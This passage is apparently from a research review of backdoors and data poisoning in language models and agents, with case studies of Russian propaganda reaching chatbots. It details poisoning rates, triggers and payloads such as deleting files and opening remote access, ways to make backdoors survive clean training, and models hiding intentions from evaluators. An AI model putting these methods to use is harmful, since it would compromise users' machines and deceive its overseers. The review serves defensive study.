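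Clean training seems more likely to remove a backdoor when the clean data contradicts the payload. Both jailbreaks disappeared after training on data that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning study, the trigger was an ordinary phrase at the end of a harmful request, so learning to refuse the request without the phrase could easily carry over to the request with it. In the agent experiment, DPO did not remove the backdoor. The preference data came from the same collection of safety conversations, which contains little that would discourage a terminal command.

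That comparison favours the payload explanation, but it isn't a fair test of DPO. With 9,369 pairs, three passes and 128 pairs per batch, the agents received only about 220 DPO updates, at a fortieth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning. Such light training might not have removed a jailbreak either. Training on tens of thousands of correct terminal commands, which were much closer to the payload, also failed to remove the backdoor.

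A backdoor can be harder to remove if the model learned it strongly. Zhan and colleagues start from the equation for how a training step on one text changes the loss on another. It gives two reasons why a backdoor might survive clean training. The backdoor's loss may have started very low, meaning the model was very likely to produce the payload, or the clean gradient may not push against it. The team made versions of one model with backdoors of different strengths but similar alignment between the clean and backdoor gradients. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. In other comparisons, backdoors whose gradients conflicted less with clean training also tended to keep higher success rates.

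The equation holds only for a small step, and the team couldn't vary the two factors completely independently. An attacker who supplies the model can still use both factors. When the team adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model before release to improve both, the final success rate rose from 20% to 76%.

Differences in strength could explain some of the contrast between the agent experiment, which used 500,000 documents, and the jailbreak, which used 90 examples. The variety of the poison may also matter. By a rough calculation, Graf and colleagues showed their largest model 52 million tokens of poison for each pair of companies, but this was only 40 short texts, each repeated about 26,000 times. The agent experiment combined 10,000 topics with 50 styles of document. A rule learned from thousands of contexts may last longer than a few memorised sentences, but none of these studies changed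 only the variety of the poison.

**The evidence is mixed on whether poison works better as ordinary prose.** In the agent experiment, declarations worked much better than demonstrations. The preference experiment suggests the opposite. In its largest model, poison written as a labelled chat still had an effect of 2.6 points after fine-tuning, and poison labelled as questions and answers had an effect of 2.2. The same kind of text without labels had none. But this is a weak test of declarations, because the unlabelled texts were still questions with answers and didn't state a rule about how a model should behave.

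A high learning rate can remove a backdoor that a low one leaves in place. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the 2024 study on open-weight Llama models, reports that an unusual kind of fine-tuning removed backdoors from models with 70 billion parameters in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Developers choose learning rates to make a model useful, and a rate high enough to remove a backdoor can also damage the model's abilities.

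Model size probably matters too, but the studies disagree on whether larger models keep more or less of what was planted. Larger agents kept more of the planted command, while larger models kept less of the planted preference. Clean preference training removed the jailbreak at every size, and among the credential-stealing agents, the middle size kept the most planted behaviour. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger in models of several sizes, using equally varied poison, and then give all the models identical post-training.

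### Suppressed or removed?

An attack success rate of zero after clean training doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In the replication study, researchers built five models with a trigger that made them repeat a hostile sentence. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one model. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate appeared to remove it from four, apparently because the models learned to talk like a pirate in response to any prompt, even one containing the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back.

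In some runs the backdoor also returned without any such change. Its success rate fell early in clean training and rose again later, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped to test the model at the low point would have wrongly concluded that clean training had removed the backdoor.

The replication also casts doubt on simple rules about which backdoors last. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more durable when the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, but the replication found the opposite. More backdoor training generally made a backdoor more durable, yet the most durable one was in an 8-billion-parameter model that had received the least. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also seemed to affect durability. The researchers easily removed similar backdoors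 from models trained by others, and concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, because poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning either one. With the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave a success rate of 0% after clean DPO, but poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. With PPO, poisoning the preference data did almost nothing by itself, but it kept an existing backdoor working in the larger models.

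In those runs, however, the poisoned preference training came straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, when the backdoor was still active, so the attacker only had to stop it from fading. In a more informative test, the team planted a backdoor in fine-tuning, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor didn't come back, so clean DPO had removed it for practical purposes, at least against that attack. Their experiments do show that a developer assessing the poison in one dataset should also consider the poison that might be in the next.

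Developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger can also train against it deliberately. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied one such defence. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new payload. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when this training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when it taught the model to acknowledge the trigger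 and refuse.

This is more promising than ordinary clean training, although the study covers one base model and the defender must first put a backdoor into the model. Huang and colleagues also looked inside one of the treated models. It answered normally when given the original trigger, but its intermediate layers still made words associated with the trigger more likely. It is unknown whether later training could turn that remnant back into a working backdoor. Every success rate in these studies also comes from researchers who already knew the trigger, which a developer with a real compromised model may not know.

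## What if the attacker supplies the model or works for its developer?

An attacker who publishes a finished model chooses the data and the training method, and can test the backdoor before release. An outsider who poisons web text has to get it past the developer's filters and then hope that its effect survives training. An employee of the developer may have almost as much freedom as an attacker who publishes their own model. Customers also have to consider that the developer itself could be the attacker, since they usually can't see how it trained the model.

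### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

Some model files can contain program code as well as weights. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to share models, lets a file include instructions that the computer runs while loading it. Malicious code in such a file runs before the model processes any prompts, and the model itself may be normal. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites a 2024 news story about 100 models with malicious code in their files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

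Malicious code hidden in a model file is a fairly ordinary malware problem. A scanner can search the file for suspicious instructions without running them, and newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their labels, so there is no place for the code.

Neither measure helps if the model learned the malicious behaviour in training. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned. No line of the file contains that instruction. Crude tampering can still stand out. For example, frontier agents spotted edits to fewer than ten neurons. But fine-tuning makes small changes to a great many weights, whether or not the data is poisoned.

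If the model runs as an agent, both attacks can end with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The model can write a program that the software around it will run, even though the weights themselves contain no program.

### Three ways to compromise an agent

Companies often build agents from parts that others supply. They download a base model, collect traces (records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task) and fine-tune the model on them. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker tampers with the traces, the environment where an agent produces them, or the base model.

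The experiments used two standard benchmarks. In one, the agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and in the other it carries out tasks on websites. In both, the payload was a call that sent private information to the attacker's server.

| What the attacker tampers with | Setting | Poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning traces | Shop | 100 traces (2.5%) | 97.1% |
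| Fine-tuning traces | Websites | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Collection environment | Shop | 200 traces (5%) | 100% |
| Collection environment | Websites | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |
| Base model | Airline | 50% when planting the backdoor | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Base model | Websites | 25% when planting the backdoor | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

The attacker poses as a data provider and mixes poisoned traces with good ones. In the shop, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave a 1% success rate, and 100 gave 97.1%. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a similar threshold in their credential-stealing agent, but the outcome near it depended on chance, so the exact figure of 100 may not mean much. On websites, 225 examples was the smallest number that had any effect.

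The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer who checked only task scores would have missed the attack. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The choice of trigger greatly affected how often the attack worked. On websites, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger written as ordinary page text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of about the same length. The pretraining experiment on terminal agents showed a similar pattern, but its two triggers appeared in different kinds of requests. Boisvert and colleagues tested both triggers on the same benchmark, so the wording itself is more likely to explain the difference.

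**A poisoned environment.** Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong "teacher" model explore websites and tools by itself, then train a cheaper "student" on its traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant a prompt injection in it. If the teacher follows the injection, the mistake becomes a training example, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset. In the website test, the traces also had to pass two rounds of checks by other models, which inferred each trace's goal and scored its quality.

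After fine-tuning, the student obeyed the same injection in 100% of shop tasks and 91.7% of website tasks, up from 17% and 41%. The trigger was the injected instruction itself rather than a harmless phrase, so the attack made the student more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection. The operator of the finished agent could still look for that instruction in the input.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. Before fine-tuning, the website student completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks, so it may sometimes have ignored the injection because it couldn't carry out the instruction. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would be a fairer baseline.

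To test a backdoored base model, the team planted a backdoor using far more poisoned data than an outsider could realistically place, then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. In the customer-service setting, they moved the agent from the shop to the airline and used up to 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 were airline sessions. In the website setting, they used the original dataset with all the malicious examples removed. The backdoor survived almost intact in both settings.

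Clean training had reduced the success rate of the credential-stealing backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted to between 7% and 20%. The difference may be partly due to the clean data, which in the agent tests never included a trigger followed by harmless behaviour. The strength of the original backdoor probably matters too, and someone who supplies the model can make it as strong as they like.

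### A compromised coding agent

Minnich and colleagues warned in November 2026 that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could hijack coding agents. Three of the Microsoft researchers who wrote that warning also worked with Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta*, which examines how much effort such an attack takes. In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it with a claim about its abilities, and then has no further control over it.

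Coding agents run inside a harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools and carries out its actions. In these experiments, the trigger was in something the agent read while working, such as a file in a code repository. The payload was a tool call, a structured request that the harness executes directly. One payload deleted the user's project files, another reported every command the user typed, and the third gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

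They started with about 2,400 successful coding sessions recorded from a larger model. To poison a session, they inserted the trigger into something the agent had read and rewrote the agent's next turn so that it noted the trigger in its reasoning and made the harmful call. For the two payloads that left the project intact, the agent then finished the user's task as usual. They also included a copy of each poisoned session without the trigger or payload, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger rather than its surroundings.

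The study gives the poison rate, ρ, relative to the clean sessions alone. Because each poisoned session has a clean twin, the share of poison in the full training set is

share = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A rate of 50% therefore means 1,200 poisoned sessions out of 4,800, or 25%.

At poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of tests on tasks similar to the training data. In five unfamiliar code repositories, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at the lower rate and 84% to 95% at the higher one. At rates of 10% or less (up to about 240 poisoned sessions), it never worked in the unfamiliar repositories, though it sometimes worked on familiar tasks.

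This affects how far the figure of 100 poisoned traces can be trusted. Boisvert and colleagues tested poisoned shop traces on other shop tasks, so their backdoor didn't have to work in a new setting. The backdoor in their base model did transfer from shop tasks to airline tasks, but 50% of that model's training data was poisoned. Planting a backdoor may take far fewer examples than making it work in whatever project the victim has.

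The attack also depended on the reasoning in the poisoned sessions. When the researchers left out the sentences acknowledging the trigger and payload, success in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9-billion-parameter model. An operator who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, although the researchers cite other work in which models carried out an attack while their reasoning looked harmless.

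Because the attacker can't choose the victim's harness, the researchers tested one payload in harnesses that the models hadn't met in training.

| Harness | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used for the training sessions) | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

They attribute the drop in Codex CLI to its different format for running commands. An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. In a separate test, the models were meant to respond to the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. Someone who knew the exact trigger could therefore have missed the backdoor if they tested these models in a different harness from the one they planned to use.

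### Would anyone adopt such a model?

Planting a backdoor often makes a model perform worse, which limits how many people will use it. The smaller *Kerkoporta* model's score initially fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on a benchmark of real software bugs, and from 31.0% to 24.1% on a set of terminal tasks. After twelve steps of reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 40.9% and 35.6%. The model now beat the original on terminal tasks, which the researchers point out would give victims a reason to choose it.

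However, the original model hadn't received the extra reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear that the backdoored model would beat a competing model without a backdoor that had the same training. The larger model recovered less, scoring 47.3% on the software bugs after 22 steps, compared with 54.3% before the attack. Its scores came close to the original's only when the researchers left out attempts that ran out of time, and a user would probably notice if an agent often did that.

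*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that most poisoning experiments rely on cheap fine-tuning, and that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to reach production. That seems right for a large developer, which wouldn't build its product on a stranger's checkpoint. It is less reassuring for the many people who download fine-tuned models to run on their own computers and may check little beyond a benchmark score.

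Cost is no obstacle. The researchers did the backdoor fine-tuning for each *Kerkoporta* model on a single data-centre GPU. In July 2026 the British security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 to plant a backdoor in an open-weight model with ten training examples, according to ThreatCluster, a site that tracks security news. The backdoor allowed remote code execution. Ten examples is consistent with earlier results, since Lelle's attack sometimes worked with five. But making a backdoor reliable in unfamiliar projects takes more than showing that it can work.

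Testing a model before adopting it may not be enough either. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) created models that performed well and behaved harmlessly when released, but turned harmful after users fine-tuned them on benign data. Developers who download a base model usually intend to fine-tune it. With a model like this, fine-tuning would trigger the harmful behaviour, so they would have to repeat their safety tests after every round of training.

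### Insiders: sabotage and subversion

An insider can compromise a model without persuading anyone to download anything. Someone who can edit a company's training data can add poisoned text directly, bypassing the crawler and the filters, and an insider with access to the training code may not need poisoned text.

The best-known case was at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The BBC reported in October 2024 that ByteDance had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The company denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected. Reuters reported in November that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and accusing the intern of tampering with code. These are an employer's allegations of disrupted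 training, and ByteDance didn't say anyone had planted a hidden behaviour in a model.

Banerjee and Aarne call an attack sabotage when it makes a model less capable or makes it waste computing power. In subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model itself serve the attacker's interests.

They expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily by monitoring performance and running benchmarks. They also doubt that governments would invest much in sabotage at current levels of AI capability, but think this could change once AI becomes central to weapons. They cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Triton, an attack on industrial control systems. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims don't want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. Small losses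 of capability might also be hard to tell from an ordinary disappointing training run.

Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three grades:

- **Systematic bias.** The model favours one side in politics, for example the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this the least worrying grade because standard evaluations can reveal it.
- **Basic backdoors.** The model does harm when it meets a trigger. They consider this already feasible, and the experiments on agents support them.
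- **Secret loyalties.** The model works towards the attacker's goals in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and plans for itself how to advance them.

A "basic" backdoor can be more selective than the term suggests. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a poisoned coding agent's backdoor activates only if the agent recognises an American codebase and also finds a particular name, such as that of a company or government agency. The developer's own tests are unlikely to include that name. The *Kerkoporta* models that needed both a trigger and a particular tool are a working example of a two-part condition.

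A secret loyalty would be much harder to find, because there would be no trigger to search for and the model could hide its intentions from evaluators. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models didn't yet have the situational awareness, intelligence or agency to carry out a scheme for someone else, but might acquire them in the near future. An attacker might be able to plant the inclination before then, since models can pick up broad traits from narrow training data. A more capable model later trained on the same data might act on that inclination more effectively.

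The attackers in the coding-agent scenario combine inside and outside access. Foreign intelligence officers steal several engineers' passwords, work out how the company filters its training data, and then flood public code repositories with text that will pass the filters. Knowing the filters should help more with repositories than with website comments, because someone who creates a repository controls all of it, while a comment's survival depends mostly on the surrounding page. The attackers use their inside access only to collect information, so a company that watched for unauthorised changes to its data wouldn't find any.

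### When the customer suspects the developer

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity to exclude "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change that the developer deliberately makes and hides from its customers would also violate it. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, brought suspicion of such changes before two American courts.

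The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued, based on its training and testing of Claude, that the model wasn't safe for either. After negotiations failed, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government said it distrusted the company and, according to Lawfare, feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products.

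Anthropic won the first ruling. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the law the government had relied on (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 27 August 2026).

The government's original risk assessment assumed that Anthropic would have backdoor access to Claude after deployment. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that the company had no such access. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which was only a contractual limit. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and the court found no articulable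 basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

However, a developer can also influence a model before deployment, through training. Anthropic trained Claude, and whatever it put into the weights would stay there after it handed them over. The ruling on access therefore answers a concern about the deployed service but doesn't rule out an upstream attack by the developer.

To a customer, a refusal that comes from ordinary safety training can look the same as one that someone planted to obstruct its work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency considered the restrictions malicious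 or even negligent.

The other case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority held the defence secretary responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. The majority also found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit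 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Any company that trains a model can influence it in ways a customer can't see, so this ability doesn't explain why Anthropic would be a greater risk than its competitors. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with another closed model, it has to trust that model's developer instead. Anthropic had also stated its two restrictions openly in a contract, whereas restrictions in a subverted model would be hidden. The appeals ruling is therefore better evidence of how much freedom the government has to act on distrust than of whether anyone tampered with Claude.

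On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

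## Have attackers already changed what public models learn?

Researchers who poison their own models know what they planted and can measure the result. Someone who suspects that an outsider has poisoned a public model usually can't see its training data and has no clean copy to compare it with. To show that this has happened, they would have to establish four things separately:

1. Someone published the content.
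2. A crawler collected it.
3. A developer trained the model on it.
4. That training changed the model's behaviour.

Any of these steps can fail even if the previous one succeeds. Developers' filters discard most of the pages that crawlers collect. A model can train on a false article without repeating its claims, because it has usually trained on accurate articles too. Clean fine-tuning can also weaken anything planted during pretraining, as it did with the preferences that Graf and colleagues studied.

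Retrieval makes the fourth step especially hard to establish. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim from an article it just found, and its answer may look just like one from a model that learned the claim in training. Dates can help distinguish the two cases, since a model can't have learned from an article that appeared after its developer collected the training data. A better test is to switch off web search and ask again.

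### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy and automatically translate articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The term "LLM grooming" comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. Its researchers counted 97 sites in the network and picked ten at random. Those ten published 2,134 articles in 48 hours, from which the researchers estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million a year. One site accounted for over half of the sample, so the estimate is rough. The researchers think it is too low, because the sample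 left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies of one another, and developers often remove duplicates before training.

Hardly anyone reads these sites. The American one had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites had no search function, and scrolling sometimes didn't work. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was software, including the crawlers that collect text for language models. It presented grooming as one of three possible motives, which could all apply at once. The network might also be trying to saturate the web so that more people come across its claims, or to make the claims more believable by repeating them in many places.

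The evidence for the grooming motive is suggestive at best. The American Sunlight Project says the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that tracks misinformation, dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Badly made sites with few readers could also come from a low-budget operation that needs to appear active. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

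John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist who runs fake local news sites from Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He later boasted that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, according to a commentary by Alena Radina for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Nobody has published evidence for that figure.

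### Do chatbots repeat the network's claims?

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

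Those links suggest that the chatbots retrieved the articles while answering, rather than learning the claims in training. One chatbot, for example, repeated a claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, on 6 March, which is far too soon for a developer to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model.

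The other false answers are harder to explain. About 151 answers repeated a claim, so at least 95 had no link to a Pravda article. The chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or accepted the question's premise. The published totals combine all three kinds of request, so they don't show how many false answers came from requests for misinformation. The audit also had no comparison group of similar claims that the network hadn't spread. In a 2024 NewsGuard audit of claims from Dougan's sites, chatbots repeated them 32% of the time, so the rate may have little to do with Pravda.

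Other writers have treated the audit as evidence about training. NewsGuard mostly described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, though it also discussed training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, turned this into a statement that developers had incorporated the network's content into their training data. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, applies the term "LLM grooming" to both training and retrieval, and describes the network as "measurably contaminating major Western LLMs". Under this broad definition, a link in a search result can count as contamination of a model.

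The figure of 3.6 million articles changed in a similar way. The American Sunlight Project estimated a yearly publishing rate from samples taken in January and February 2025. NewsGuard reported the figure as the number of articles published in 2024 and wrote that they "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The estimate covers only how much the network published, the first of the four steps.

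In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers, down from 52% on the same measure in March. If the two sets of questions were similar, companies had fixed about half of the problem within a few months. They could have done so without retraining a model, by blocking sites or changing how their chatbots search.

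### Gaps in the available information

Alyukov and colleagues suggest instead that chatbots link to Pravda because of "data voids", which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about such a topic, a search may find only propaganda, even if nobody set out to influence the chatbot.

To compare this explanation with grooming, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of these used the links to support a false claim.

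The links depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

If the network had influenced chatbots broadly, Alyukov and colleagues would have expected links for all three types. They conclude that chatbots cited Pravda because they had little else to cite.

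Their results fit that explanation well, but poisoned training data might produce a similar pattern. Training data contains many accurate articles on well-known topics, but it may contain none that counter a claim about 13 secret laboratories in Armenia. Training on Pravda articles would therefore probably also have the most effect on obscure topics. The dates are better evidence against training in this case, because the team modelled its most specific questions on Pravda stories from February and March 2025, only weeks before the test. They also asked every chatbot for links, which encouraged it to search.

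The two studies used different methods, so 5% and NewsGuard's 33.55% don't necessarily contradict each other. Alyukov and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, while many of NewsGuard's requests assumed or asked for the false claim. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, which companies had by then had more than six weeks to read. Their study covered only three well-known claims, all in English, so it can't rule out problems elsewhere. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, well above the average.

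Radina also found no links to Pravda in an informal test for UTS. ChatGPT and Copilot used mainstream sources to answer a general question about Russia's motives, and both rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, draws the same distinction between training and retrieval. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, he explained that a model's training data has a cutoff date and that the model gets anything later from outside sources. He sees flooding data voids as an old tactic, used on search engines during the Syrian civil war, and recommends filling the voids with reliable information.

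Nimmo is right about the distinction, but it doesn't show that older propaganda is missing from OpenAI's training data. The company has an interest in the answer, and Nimmo declined to give operational details of how it filters out propaganda networks, so outsiders can't check.

### Propaganda designed for search

A data void doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can seek one out or create one. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, raises the possibility that hostile states target these gaps. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those that Western media cover thoroughly.

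In *GEO for Geopolitics* (2026), Miller, Perry and Devine of the British think tank Demos studied a more selective operation. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned models from five companies about them in English, German and French. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting content into chatbots' answers.

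In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), 16.6% of 3,000 chatbot answers served the operation's aims by endorsing its claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claims. In one case, a Mistral model supported a story about President Zelensky's supposed cryptocurrency mining by citing the foundation's own months-long "investigation".

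These results concern retrieval. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes the tactic as working on the live web "without touching the model at all". The answers contained 437 different links to a group of related sites, which made a single source look like many.

The team argues that the operation set up its pages for AI systems to read, noting that 98% of the pages they checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. That is weak evidence of intent, because crawlers can read most websites unless the owner tells them not to. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with invented stories about one time in six when asked leading questions about them, but disputes that this proves Russia set up the sites to manipulate AI.

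It's also unclear how often ordinary users would see such answers. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the researchers had used a retired model, which was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the test used its raw model, not its finished product, which has additional checks.

### Searching Common Crawl

The evidence so far covers what the network published and what chatbots found by searching. In April 2026 DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, investigated whether propaganda had also reached models through training. Its researchers looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, had memorised any of it. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so they gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

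| Content | Found in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most of it appeared after the model's cutoff |
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT on US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
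| Websites in the pro-Chinese Glassbridge network | Pages without the article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | Yes | Almost word for word |

This establishes the second step for the Pravda network. A year earlier, Common Crawl had held only 37 articles from the English-language site. The network makes its pages easy to collect by publishing a sitemap, a list of addresses that crawlers can follow. But Glassbridge's articles load only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

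The third step is unproven for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023. It also can't be assumed, because Common Crawl had collected thousands of Doppelgänger pages, yet the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

The RT article is the best evidence that a public model trained on state propaganda, but Meta could have got the text from somewhere other than Common Crawl, since websites copy RT's articles widely. The model's ability to recite the article also doesn't show that it presents its claims as true. The researchers didn't test whether the article made the finished chatbot's answers about biolabs worse, so evidence for the fourth step is missing.

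DFRLab still expects the Pravda material to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. But those documents taught the model to respond to a trigger with gibberish, and no clean text contradicted that link, whereas much accurate reporting contradicts Pravda's better-known claims.

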